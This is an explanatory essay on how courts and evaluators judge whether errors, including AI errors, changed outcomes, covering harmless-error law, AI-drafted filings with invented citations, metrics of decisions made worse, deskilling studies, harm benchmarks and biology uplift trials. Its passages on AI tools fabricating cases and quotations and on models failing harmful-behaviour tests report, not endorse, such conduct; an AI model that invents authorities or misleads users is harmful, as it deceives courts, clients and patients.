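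These figures don't show how often harmless-error rulings are wrong, because the study includes only people later found innocent. A person's innocence also doesn't prove that a particular error caused the conviction. James Tillman spent 16 years in prison in Connecticut after a rape victim mistakenly identified him. He had challenged the judge's instructions to the jury on identification on appeal, but the court held that better instructions would not have changed the outcome. DNA later showed that the victim had identified the wrong man. Wetmore writes that it showed that the supposedly harmless errors had contributed to the conviction, but the jury might have believed the victim whatever the judge had said.

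Exonerations are stronger evidence against relying on apparent guilt. When a court upholds a conviction because the remaining evidence is overwhelming, its decision depends on that evidence being sound, but in these cases the evidence pointed to an innocent person.

The remaining evidence may also come from the same mistake. Idaho police questioned Christopher Tapp about a murder over several long interviews and fed him details of the crime. An appeal court ruled that they had taken some of his statements illegally, but called their use harmless, partly because he had made similar admissions in later interviews. He was cleared in 2019, after genetic genealogy led police to another man, who confessed. The court had considered a trial without the illegal statements but with the later ones. If the police had respected Tapp's rights from the start, he might never have made the later admissions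 either.

Wetmore suggests holding hearings to test the remaining evidence when it includes types common in wrongful convictions, such as confessions and eyewitness identifications. He also discusses a proposal to have jurors fill in a form after the verdict, saying how much weight they gave to disputed evidence. This would help show whether the evidence contributed to the verdict, though people do not always know what influenced them. He warns that judges may become less willing to find errors if it becomes harder to call them harmless.

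### Testing an error with mock jurors

Edwards proposes measuring the effect of an error by experiment. Researchers would describe the actual trial to one group of potential jurors and an error-free version to another, then use their answers to estimate how likely a jury would be to convict in each case:

Effect of the error = P(guilty | actual trial) − P(guilty | error-free trial)

Although the real jury convicted, the probability of conviction in the actual trial is less than 1, because another jury might have acquitted on the same evidence. If 85% of juries would convict in the actual trial and 70% would convict without the error, the error raised the probability of conviction by 15 percentage points.

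A court then has to decide how large an effect it can tolerate. Edwards argues that *Strickland* places the limit somewhere between 0 and 50 percentage points, and suggests 10. If courts asked only whether the more likely verdict changed, a defendant whose chance of acquittal fell from 51% to 49% would get a new trial, while one whose chance fell much further, from 75% to 55%, would not.

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the experiment is inconclusive. Suppose the limit for a harmless effect is 10 points. A defendant could prove harm if the plausible range for the effect were 11 to 19 points, and the prosecution could prove harmlessness if it were 4 to 8. A range of 6 to 14 would prove neither, so whichever side had the burden would lose.

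Applying the 10-point limit to every test is hard to defend. Edwards bases it on the view that proof beyond a reasonable doubt means at least 90% certainty of guilt, but being 90% sure of guilt is different from accepting a 10-point rise in the chance of conviction. If 1,000 defendants had trials with an error that raised the chance of conviction by 8 points, about 80 more would be convicted because of it. A court could hardly call that error harmless beyond a reasonable doubt under *Chapman*, though the limit is more plausible for *Strickland*.

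The experiments would also need roughly 370 mock verdicts for each version of the trial to show that a measured effect of 15 points was really above 10. With full juries of 12, that would take nearly 9,000 people. Edwards would instead survey individual jurors and estimate jury verdicts from their votes, which is much cheaper but adds another source of error. Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison because of their answers.

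Even a perfect experiment on juries, like a perfect drug trial, could not show exactly how many individual outcomes changed. If 85% of juries convicted with the error and 70% convicted without it, anywhere from 18% to 35% of the juries that convicted with the error might have acquitted without it. Under *Strickland*, a judge might order a new trial at either end of that range, but a defendant who had to show that an acquittal was more likely than not would lose at both.

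## AI errors under the legal prejudice tests

In 2024 a US judge applied *Strickland*, the test for poor work by a defence lawyer, to an error by an AI program. The defendant was Prakazrel Michel, a founding member of the hip-hop group the Fugees. A federal jury in Washington, D.C., had convicted him on ten counts in April 2023, finding that he had passed money from the Malaysian financier Low Taek Jho to Barack Obama's 2012 campaign through other donors, secretly lobbied for Low and the Chinese government, and tampered with witnesses. Michel asked for a new trial, alleging fourteen errors, including that his lawyer, David Kenner, had used AI to write the closing argument.

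### A misattributed song lyric

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *United States v. Michel* (2024), the defence team asked the AI program for a "powerful, emotionally compelling closing argument" with lyrics from "Ghetto Superstar". The draft also quoted "every single day, every time I pray, I'll be missing you", a line from a Puff Daddy song. Kenner, the defence lawyer, didn't notice the mistake and told the jury that the line was by the Fugees. He also used parts of the draft about the presumption of innocence and the lack of concrete evidence.

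Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly asked whether there was a reasonable probability of a different verdict if Kenner had attributed the lyric correctly. Michel had not explained how there could be. The AI-written passage contained only general appeals for sympathy and one quoted lyric, and did not discuss any of the evidence. She did not have to decide whether relying on the program was bad lawyering, because a *Strickland* claim fails if the defendant does not show prejudice.

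She seems right about the lyric. The prosecution had called 19 witnesses, seven of whom had received money from Michel for the campaign. Michel testified that he gave people money to donate in their own names because he had reached his own limit. A more moving passage would not have helped his claim much either, because under *Strickland* courts disregard the chance that a jury would acquit out of sympathy.

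Michel argued that, besides misattributing the lyric, the AI-written closing misunderstood the charges, mixed up the schemes and ignored weaknesses in the government's case. The error changed almost nothing if the baseline is the same speech with the right musician named, but the difference could be much larger if the baseline is the speech a well-prepared lawyer would have written without the program.

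The judge found that only one portion of the speech came from the program, and she attributed the other alleged flaws to Kenner himself. Kenner explained the strategy behind them, and she held that it was reasonable, even if other arguments might have appealed more to the jury. Her decision therefore offers little guidance on cases in which an AI tool shapes the whole defence.

Michel also tried to avoid having to prove prejudice by arguing that Kenner had a conflict of interest. Courts presume prejudice when an actual conflict harms a lawyer's work. If the judge had found such a conflict, Michel would not have had to show that the closing argument made any difference to the verdict. After the trial, the program's maker, EyeLevel, put out a press release that quoted Kenner calling the program "an absolute game changer" and named as a partner a company that Kenner part-owned with Alon Israely,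 another member of the defence team. Michel said the two men had used his trial to promote a product. In the part of the ruling reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fugees Rapper Pras Michel Not Entitled to New Trial*, the judge found that neither man had a financial interest in EyeLevel, so the presumption did not apply.

Michel received a 14-year sentence and appealed. An appeals court refused him bail in March 2026 (MLex, *Rap star Pras Michel denied bail pending appeal by US appeals court*, 2026), and his appeal was still pending when he entered prison on 30 April (Curcio, *Pras Michel Reports to Federal Prison to Begin 14-Year Sentence*, 2026).

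### Whether AI errors need their own test

Aidid (2026), in *Harmless AI Error*, argues that courts need more specific standards for AI errors. A large language model converts words to numbers and back, which is unlike how a person reasons or investigates, so its mistakes can be hard to anticipate or notice. Judges may then struggle to tell how a mistake affected the defendant, and the technology may hide a violation of the defendant's constitutional rights.

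Aidid proposes an "AI error threshold" based on arbitrariness. Errors below the threshold would go through ordinary harmless-error review, while those above it would receive stricter scrutiny, similar to that for structural errors, which lead to a new trial without proof of any effect.

AI errors can be difficult to trace. In a hypothetical case, a face-recognition tool wrongly matches a man to footage of a robbery. Police put his photograph in a line-up, and a witness picks him out. At the trial, the jury hears from the witness but not about the tool. The defence may never learn of the match. If it does, an appeal court might disregard the match, see that the witness's identification remains, and call the error harmless, although the witness would never have seen the photograph without the match.

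But a false tip from an informant could lead to the same line-up. Human errors can also stay hidden for years, as the mistaken identification in James Tillman's case did. AI errors are sometimes easier to trace. In Michel's case, the judge could compare the team's request, the program's time-stamped output and a transcript of the speech line by line. She could not have done that if Kenner had thought of the idea himself. If police keep the footage and the same version of a face-recognition tool, an expert can also run the search again.

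AI errors differ in scale because one faulty tool can make the same mistake in every case where police use it. That is a good reason to review all of those cases, but it doesn't show that the mistake affected each verdict.

Treating more errors as structural would not help anyone find them either, though disclosure rules might. In October 2026, the Superior Court in Cherokee County, Georgia, began requiring lawyers to disclose any use of AI in their filings, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026).

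Whether a decision was arbitrary is a better dividing line than whether it used AI. A judge who decided a bail application by tossing a coin would wrong the defendant even if the coin gave the right answer, because the defendant was entitled to a decision based on reasons. The same is true if the judge copies the answer from an AI system that reached it for reasons unrelated to the case. A rule against arbitrary decisions would cover both cases without mentioning AI.

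The rule would also have to specify what must be arbitrary. The evidence against Michel does not explain why the program chose a Puff Daddy lyric, but that does not make the jury's decision arbitrary. If every arbitrary AI output required a new trial, Michel would get one because of the lyric. It would make more sense to reserve automatic reversal for cases where the output replaced a decision that a judge or jury should have made.

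A broader rule could be very expensive. Suppose appeal courts find AI errors in 1,000 trials, and the error changed the verdict in 20 of them. Automatic reversal would require 1,000 new trials to help those 20 defendants. The rule would look more reasonable if the error had changed 300 verdicts, but nobody knows the real proportion. If the rule covered defence lawyers' errors, a defendant could also get a second trial because his own lawyer used a chatbot carelessly, which prosecutors cannot prevent.

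### Rulings based on invented cases

In *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, Mixon (2026) argues that California's appeal courts should automatically reverse decisions that rest on invented legal authority, without inquiring into prejudice. Mixon, the managing attorney at one of those courts, reasons that an appeal court can't check how the judge reached the result if the cited cases don't exist. Redoing a written ruling also takes much less work than repeating a trial.

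The title refers to the opposing view, that an appeal court may uphold a correct result even if the judge reached it for the wrong reasons. Some American lawyers call this the tipsy coachman rule, after a poem in which a drunk coachman still gets the carriage home. Suppose a judge cites three invented cases when refusing to exclude evidence, but a real, binding decision requires the same result. The appeal judges can find that decision themselves, and sending the case back would take months and produce the same result.

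That argument works well for pure questions of law. It is weaker when a ruling depends on the judge's assessment of something like whether a witness who has changed their story is believable, because an appeal court that never saw the witness can't easily judge that. An order full of invented cases is also reason to doubt that the judge who signed it thought carefully about the rest of it.

Mixon's rule would still leave some questions about causation. A court would no longer ask whether the result would have been the same without the invented case, but it would have to decide whether the order "rests on" that case. If an order cites nine real cases and one invented one, the court would have to judge how much the invented one contributed.

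Georgia's highest court has done roughly what Mixon recommends, though without announcing a general rule. Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years for murdering a motorist, Kenneth Herring, asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to write her briefs opposing the request and to draft an order for the judge, and she didn't check the citations. The judge signed the order in September 2025.

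The justices asked about the citations when they heard Payne's appeal. According to the Georgia Supreme Court's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), nine citations in the order referred to cases that did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for. Leslie then identified twelve more bad citations in her trial-court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court.

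In May 2026 the court vacated the order denying a new trial. It told the trial court to issue a new order without fictitious or misattributed citations, and barred the lawyers on both sides from drafting it. The justices did not ask whether the trial judge would have refused Payne's request anyway, and they did not rule on her conviction. They also suspended Leslie from practising before them for six months and admonished her and her office. Two justices dissented, but only from the criticism of the district attorney.

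A new order, rather than a new murder trial, seems the right remedy for that error. The trial court may well refuse Payne's request again, leaving her no better off. But she was entitled to a decision from a judge, and the order she got was largely the work of the opposing lawyer and a program that generated fake cases.

The case also shows how much the harm from an AI error depends on later checks. Georgia's chief justice has said that the harm from invented citations is "relatively minimal so long as judges read the cases" (*Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). If the trial judge had looked up the citations, the error would have been a near miss.

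### Sanctions whatever the effect

Courts punish lawyers for invented citations even when the citations don't fool the judges. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs contained AI-generated quotations and cases that did not exist. TDCAA (2025), a Texas prosecutors' association, reports that the court had "detected (and rejected)" them. The lawyer said he hadn't known that AI could make up authorities, but the court answered that he had a duty to read the cases he cited.

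A prejudice test would make little sense for punishing lawyers who cite invented cases. Suppose 100 lawyers file briefs with invented cases and five briefs mislead a judge. All 100 lawyers took the same risk, and whether it led to a bad ruling depended mostly on how carefully somebody else read the brief. Punishing only five would do little to deter the rest.

Invented citations also waste time, even if they don't change a ruling. The Georgia justices complained that Leslie's filings had sidetracked them from deciding Payne's appeal. Under the but-for test, that delay is an effect of the error, and it affected both Payne and the court.

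A court that catches the error early can also protect the client without estimating what the error would have done. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a federal appeals court noticed signs of AI in briefs from a court-appointed defence lawyer. His staff had written them with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw. The cases cited were real, but three citations included quotations that did not appear in the cases, and the briefs misstated what two of the cases had decided. The judges removed the lawyer, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline, despite his clean record and candour, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *United States v. Farris* (2026). They decided Farris should have a different lawyer for the appeal.

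Other courts have also punished the conduct itself. New Mexico's Supreme Court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases, but she had also neglected clients and made other false statements to courts, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

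Sanctions against a prosecutor may do nothing for the defendant. In August 2025 the non-profit Civil Rights Corps challenged the detention of Kyle Kjoller, whom a California court had denied bail. The Nevada County district attorney's office filed a response citing eight cases, three of them invented, and at first blamed "scrivener's errors", according to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*. Kjoller's lawyers asked the state appeal court to consider sanctions. The court refused, and a trial court later convicted Kjoller on several firearms charges, as Government Technology reports.

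In January 2026 the California Supreme Court directed the appeal court to order the prosecutors to explain why they should not face sanctions. The next month the prosecutors' office admitted that the errors had "all the markings" of AI hallucinations, according to Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*. The organisation had found serious citation errors in three of the office's other cases, and it asked the court to appoint a referee.

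The Supreme Court intervened over sanctions, not Kjoller's detention or conviction. His conviction doesn't show that the invented cases were harmless, because the response containing them was about whether he should be jailed before trial. If an accurate response would have led a court to release him, he lost time at liberty even though he was later found guilty.

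## Evaluation metrics that count changed outcomes

A court examines one error in one case, but a hospital choosing an AI tool has to judge it across thousands of decisions. The hospital usually starts with the tool's error rate, which measures the share of answers that are wrong, but not how many of those errors changed a decision.

Suppose clinicians diagnose 1,000 patients. They would be right in 850 cases working alone, and they are right in 900 with an AI tool. The tool could have produced this gain by fixing 50 wrong diagnoses and spoiling no right ones, like Tool A, or by fixing 120 and spoiling 70, like Tool B. Each tool gives wrong advice in 110 cases.

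| Clinician's diagnosis | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with or without the tool | 850 | 780 |
| Right only with the tool | 50 | 120 |
| Right only without the tool | 0 | 70 |
| Wrong with or without the tool | 100 | 30 |

An evaluator can calculate several metrics from these figures:

- The error rate is 11% for either tool alone and 10% for clinicians using either tool.
- The net gain, meaning the increase in correct diagnoses, is 50 cases (5 percentage points) for both.
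- The share made better is 5% for Tool A and 12% for Tool B.
- The share made worse is zero for Tool A and 7% for Tool B. Li and colleagues call this the harm rate, and pair it with a "harm value" that measures how much people lose on average.
- Errors that changed nothing are cases where the advice was wrong but the clinician would have been just as right or wrong without it. All 110 of Tool A's errors were like this. If wrong advice caused all 70 of the diagnoses that Tool B spoiled, only 40 of its errors were.

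The tools have identical error rates and net gains, so a hospital comparing only these figures would have no reason to prefer either one. But Tool B has more room for improvement. If its 70 spoiled cases all came from one old scanner, the hospital could switch the tool off for that scanner and cut the clinicians' errors from 100 to 30. Switching off Tool A would never prevent an error, because clinicians would have made all 100 remaining errors without it.

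These metrics count diagnoses, and changing a correct diagnosis to a wrong one harms the patient only if the correct one would have led to a better outcome. Comparing tools two at a time by the share of diagnoses made worse can also produce a circular ranking, as the tuberculosis example in *Counterfactual Harm* showed, so an evaluator should compare each tool with the same unaided clinicians.

### Ways to fill in the table

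An evaluator can randomly assign the tool to some clinicians or cases. This gives the two totals, 850 and 900, but not the rows of the table. Under the limits that apply to any trial, the share of cases made worse could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

Randomising access to an AI can reveal effects that reviewing its answers would miss. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online course system by 0.90. The tutor may have drawn students away from other ways of learning, which could happen even if all its answers were correct.

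A trial of two versions of a tool can also test the assumption that correct advice never does harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking at the patients for whom one version was right and the other wrong. If those patients did better on average with the version that was wrong, the assumption is false.

Another design has the same person judge the same cases with and without the tool, with a long enough gap between rounds to forget them. The eye-tracking study of mammogram readers used this design. The results can be sorted into the rows of the table, but some changes may have nothing to do with the tool, because people don't always judge the same case the same way twice. Suppose clinicians judged the same 1,000 cases twice without any tool, and in 40 cases were right the first time and wrong the second. Then as many as 40 of the 70 cases attributed to Tool B might have gone wrong anyway.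 Evaluators can measure this inconsistency by having some people work unaided both times. They can also vary which round comes first. The mammogram readers all worked unaided first, so practice may have changed their judgments in the second round.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) avoided the memory problem by giving each physician different cases under each condition. The 101 American physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. Physicians could still apply something they learned from the AI to a later case without it, so the researchers varied the order of the conditions. The plans were better on average when physicians could use AI. But the study can't show which plans the AI made worse, because no physician planned the same case both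 with and without it.

The most direct design is to record the clinician's diagnosis, show the AI's advice, and then record the diagnosis again. The person, the case and the day are the same, so there is much less random variation. But a radiologist who has to give a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice must search the whole scan. In ordinary use, with the AI's marks already on the screen, the same radiologist might search less carefully, and this design would miss any harm that results.

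### Setting a limit on harm

Some researchers want to limit in advance the share of decisions that a tool makes worse. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez) studies tools that make the user choose from a list of possible answers, called a prediction set. Such a tool does harm when someone who would have been right without it chooses wrongly from the list.

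Designers can estimate this harm before anyone uses the tool, because the method needs only the answers that people gave on their own. It assumes that as long as the right answer is on the list, shortening the list never turns a right choice into a wrong one. The tool then spoils a case only when the person was right alone and the list leaves out the right answer. If that happens in k of n test cases, and α is the highest acceptable share, the designer uses the shortest lists for which

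(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 test cases and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 9.

No experiment can check that assumption, but researchers can check a weaker one, that people do at least as well on average with a shorter list that still includes the right answer. The weaker assumption gives a range instead of a single figure. The upper end adds every case where the person answered wrongly without the list and the list includes the right answer, because a list could correct all of those answers and make just as many others wrong without lowering the average. Straitouri and colleagues often found that the range was wide.

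Tests of the method used distorted photographs that people had to sort into 16 categories. On the hardest images, people working alone were right about 77% of the time. Every system that shortened the list of categories did some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded the 1% limit. Staying within the limit would mean accepting more wrong answers overall, the same trade-off that any extra penalty for harm creates.

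*Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to conversations. The person proposes some possible answers, the AI responds with its own list, and they can repeat this several times. The user sets one limit on how often the AI may leave out a right answer that the person already had, and another on how often it may fail to supply one that the person missed.

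The software adjusts the AI's threshold after each problem, once the right answer is known. With a 5% limit, if the AI's list leaves out a right answer that the person had, the threshold moves 0.95 of a step towards longer lists. Otherwise, it moves back by 0.05 of a step. One omission therefore balances 19 problems without one, which keeps the long-run rate of these omissions at or below 1 in 20 however people behave. This method would be harder to use in a hospital than in a quiz, because it may take months to learn whether a scan contained a tumour.

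In the experiment, 50 people each completed 20 trials in which they saw a picture for one second and guessed how many shapes it contained, giving each guess as a range of three numbers. With the version of the AI limited to 5%, people whose first guess included the right number later dropped it in 5.1% of trials where the AI listed it and 35.3% of trials where it did not. With the version limited to 30%, people whose first guess missed the right number later added it 35.8% of the time when the AI listed it and 6.4% of the time when it did not.

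Hard pictures might have confused both the AI and the person, so these gaps probably overstate the AI's influence. A comparison between versions is more convincing because the researchers assigned them at random. People abandoned right answers more often with the 30% limit than with the 5% limit. The method limits the AI's omissions, not the harm they cause. In nearly two-thirds of the trials where the 5% version left out a right number that the person already had, the person kept it anyway.

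### Accurate advice that makes decisions worse

Both methods start with an answer that people reach on their own. People who see the AI's advice first may do less of their own work, and even accurate advice can then lead to worse decisions.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models someone who receives advice, decides how much more information to gather at a cost, and then acts. In its medical example, treatment helps severely ill patients a lot and mildly ill patients a little, but hurts a third group. Suppose an AI tool tells the doctor, always correctly, whether a patient is severely ill. With the paper's figures, 1,000 patients fare as follows.

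| Patients | Value of treating each one | Treated without the AI | Treated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severely ill | +3 | 86 | 100 |
| 300 mildly ill | +1 | 133 | 0 |
| 600 whom treatment hurts | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Total value | | 364 | 300 |

Without the AI, the doctor tests patients before deciding whether to treat them. With it, the doctor treats everyone the tool flags and stops testing the others, because treatment would hurt most of them and testing no longer seems worth the effort. The mildly ill patients therefore go untreated, and the total value of treatment falls by 17.6%, although the tool made no errors.

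Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states, such as ill and healthy. A study that simplified every case to those two states would therefore miss the effect. The model assumes that people weigh the value of more information correctly, which tired doctors may not do.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models workers who check an AI's drafts. If they know how often the AI is wrong, they will check less as it improves. Suppose the share of drafts with an error falls from 10% to 5%, but workers who used to catch 80% of the errors now catch 60%. Errors remain in 2% of the finished work either way, so the better AI has saved time without improving quality. In the model, this continues until the AI is accurate enough that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making the drafts easier to check, for example by adding sources, would reduce both the remaining errors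 and the time spent checking.

People can also misuse accurate advice by counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this correlation neglect. Suppose a positive blood test raises a patient's chance of having a disease from 10% to 31%, and an AI tool then points to the disease because of the same test. If the doctor treats this as new evidence of equal strength, the chance appears to be 64%, which could lead to treatment that the evidence doesn't support. In the paper's model, when the doctor and the AI share a moderate amount of evidence, a weak AI makes decisions worse but a strong enough one improves them.

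An evaluator could detect this double counting by recording the clinician's answer before showing the AI's advice. To detect the lost testing and checking, the evaluator would need a comparison group of people who never expected advice.

### When the baseline moves

Using an AI tool can also change how well people work without it. If they lose ability by relying on the tool, which is called deskilling, the unaided baseline gets worse over time.

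Suppose the clinicians are right in 900 of 1,000 cases with the tool, both at first and a year later, but their accuracy without it falls from 850 to 820 over that year. Measured against their current unaided work, the tool's net gain has risen from 50 to 80, although it works no better than before. A hospital should use 820 as the baseline to estimate what would happen if the tool failed tomorrow, and 850 to find out whether adopting the tool improved care.

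The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in four Polish endoscopy centres. As Sánchez reports, they compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so the season or a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

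A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
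| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, unaided detection did not change significantly in either group. But the results for experienced doctors are consistent with a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, and it remains uncertain whether AI causes deskilling in colonoscopy.

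Experiments on students suggest that the effect depends on how people use AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which about ten minutes of AI help with tasks such as arithmetic left people performing worse and giving up more often once they lost access to it. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates were assigned to write an essay on an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, and those with AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gains lasted for students who used it as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

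A hospital could track its own baseline by switching the tool off for a small random share of cases, but this might harm some of those patients. Test scans with known answers would be safer, though doctors may try harder when they know they are being tested.

### Expert ratings without a comparison

Many benchmarks measure harm without any of these designs. Experts or an AI model rate whether an answer could hurt somebody, but nobody establishes what the person would have done without the answer.

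Besides the physician study, *First, do NOHARM* includes a benchmark of 100 cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much harm could follow from taking or omitting them. Depending on the AI system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

That last figure is a very lenient baseline, since the alternative to AI advice is usually a doctor rather than inaction. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. An omission harms the patient only if the doctor would have ordered the test without the advice, but doesn't order it because the advice left it out. Wu and colleagues therefore say that critics of medical AI should ask "compared with what?", and they refer to potential harm if people treat the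 advice as complete.

*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) tests how models answer medical questions after someone gives them false information. A panel including clinicians and clinical students put 38.2% of the answers it reviewed in the worst category of harm. But if a patient supplied the false information and already believed it, a model that repeated it may have changed nothing. Its answer would then be a failure to help, though it would count as harm if the model were compared with a doctor who would have corrected the patient.

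*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) ran 48,540 conversations between ten AI models and simulated users. The models avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for it. Simulated users can't end up worse off, so this figure measures the models' behaviour. It could still help developers find faults before release, but it doesn't show that the models harm people in 47% of conversations, especially since many of the scenarios deliberately put pressure on the model.

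### Marginal-risk studies

Studies of misuse usually measure marginal risk by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. The difference between the groups, often called uplift, estimates how much the model adds to what people could already do. The error rate is misleading here because a correct answer to someone planning an attack may do harm and a wrong one may prevent it.

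*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, who used either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, they attempted laboratory tasks that model the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

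With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The ratio between the two success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI tended to get further through the tasks, which matters because a real attacker might have more than eight weeks to finish.

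The 2025 trial's result also applies only to the models of the time, so it should not reassure anyone about current ones. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice. It reports that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

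*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) instead tested 57 novices on computer-based tasks. Such studies are easier to repeat when a new model appears, but the results can't show whether people could do the laboratory work.

The result also depends on which ordinary tools the comparison group can use. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models for that group, so they measured the effect of having AI at all. A developer could instead compare a new model with those already available, to judge whether one more release adds to the danger. But suppose each of five releases makes success 1.3 times as likely as the one before. Every developer could truthfully report a modest increase, although together the releases would make success about 3.7 times as likely. To detect the combined increase, regulators would also have to compare each new model with a fixed baseline from before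 the first release.

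## Liability when the loss might have happened anyway

In a civil case over an AI error, the claimant usually has to prove that the defendant was careless or sold a defective product, and that the loss passes the but-for test. The claimant must show that each of these is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. A claimant who can show only a 30% chance of a different result therefore recovers nothing, even though the same chance might be enough to get a criminal defendant a new trial.

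The test appears in section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that Open Casebook reproduces. In the House of Lords case *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), Lord Nicholls explained how English courts use the standard of proof. Judges give a yes-or-no answer about what happened in the past and what would have happened without the defendant's mistake. If a worker would probably have worn safety gear that the employer failed to provide, the court treats that as certain. Judges estimate chances only for the future, for example when they increase an award because an injured hand may later develop arthritis.

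This approach has odd results when one AI system makes the same error many times. Suppose 100 patients die after an AI tool makes the same mistake in treating them, and each would have had a 30% chance of surviving without the mistake. The error caused about 30 deaths, but no family can show that their relative was probably one of the 30, so no family gets compensation. If the chance were 60%, the error would have caused about 60 deaths, and all 100 families would get full compensation.

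Human mistakes produce the same distortion, but a hospital's doctors make many different mistakes on patients with different chances, so the overpayments and underpayments partly cancel out. When one tool repeats the same error on similar patients, they don't, and a developer could pay nothing for an error that kills 45 of every 100 patients it affects.

### When two causes were each enough

Courts make an exception to the but-for test for overdetermination. In the standard example, two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so under the but-for test both people could escape liability.

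Section 27 of the Restatement prevents this by treating each act as a cause if, without the other, it would have caused the harm at the same time. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, traces the rule to an old case, *Anderson*, in which a railway's fire merged with another. According to Sebok (2024), the Restatement follows *Anderson* whether the other cause was wrongful or innocent, such as a fire started by lightning. If two hospital AI systems from different vendors each order a fatal dose of the same drug at the same moment, both vendors could be liable, even though either dose alone would have killed the patient.

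Some courts used to handle such cases with a vaguer test, asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts has followed the Restatement in dropping that test and now uses the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

The exception applies when the evidence shows that each cause was enough to produce the loss on its own. It doesn't apply when nobody knows whether the error made any difference, which is the usual problem after a missed tumour.

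### Paying for the lost chance

Some courts solve that problem by treating the lost chance of survival as the injury, an approach called loss of chance. A well-known early case is the Washington Supreme Court's *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound* (1983). Leslie Herskovits's doctors gave him cough medicine for a persistent cough. Another doctor's investigation led to a diagnosis of lung cancer about six months after the first doctors could have found it. He died at 60. The family's expert said the delay might have cut his chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%.

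The trial judge dismissed the case because Herskovits would probably have died anyway. The Washington Supreme Court reinstated it, but no opinion had the support of a majority of the nine justices. Two justices would have let a jury decide whether the increased risk was a substantial factor in the death. Four others, led by Justice Pearson, thought that this stretched causation too far. They held that the delay had probably reduced Herskovits's chance of survival, and that this loss deserved compensation in itself.

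Justice Brachtenbach, dissenting, warned against relying on statistics alone. Suppose a town has three blue taxis from one company and one yellow taxi from another, and an unidentified taxi hits a pedestrian. There is a 75% chance that it was blue, but if that were enough to establish liability, the blue company would have to pay for every unidentified taxi accident in town. The developer whose error had a 60% chance of causing each of 100 deaths is in much the same position. Paying for lost chances would be fairer to the developer, because it would pay 60% of each claim rather than all of it.

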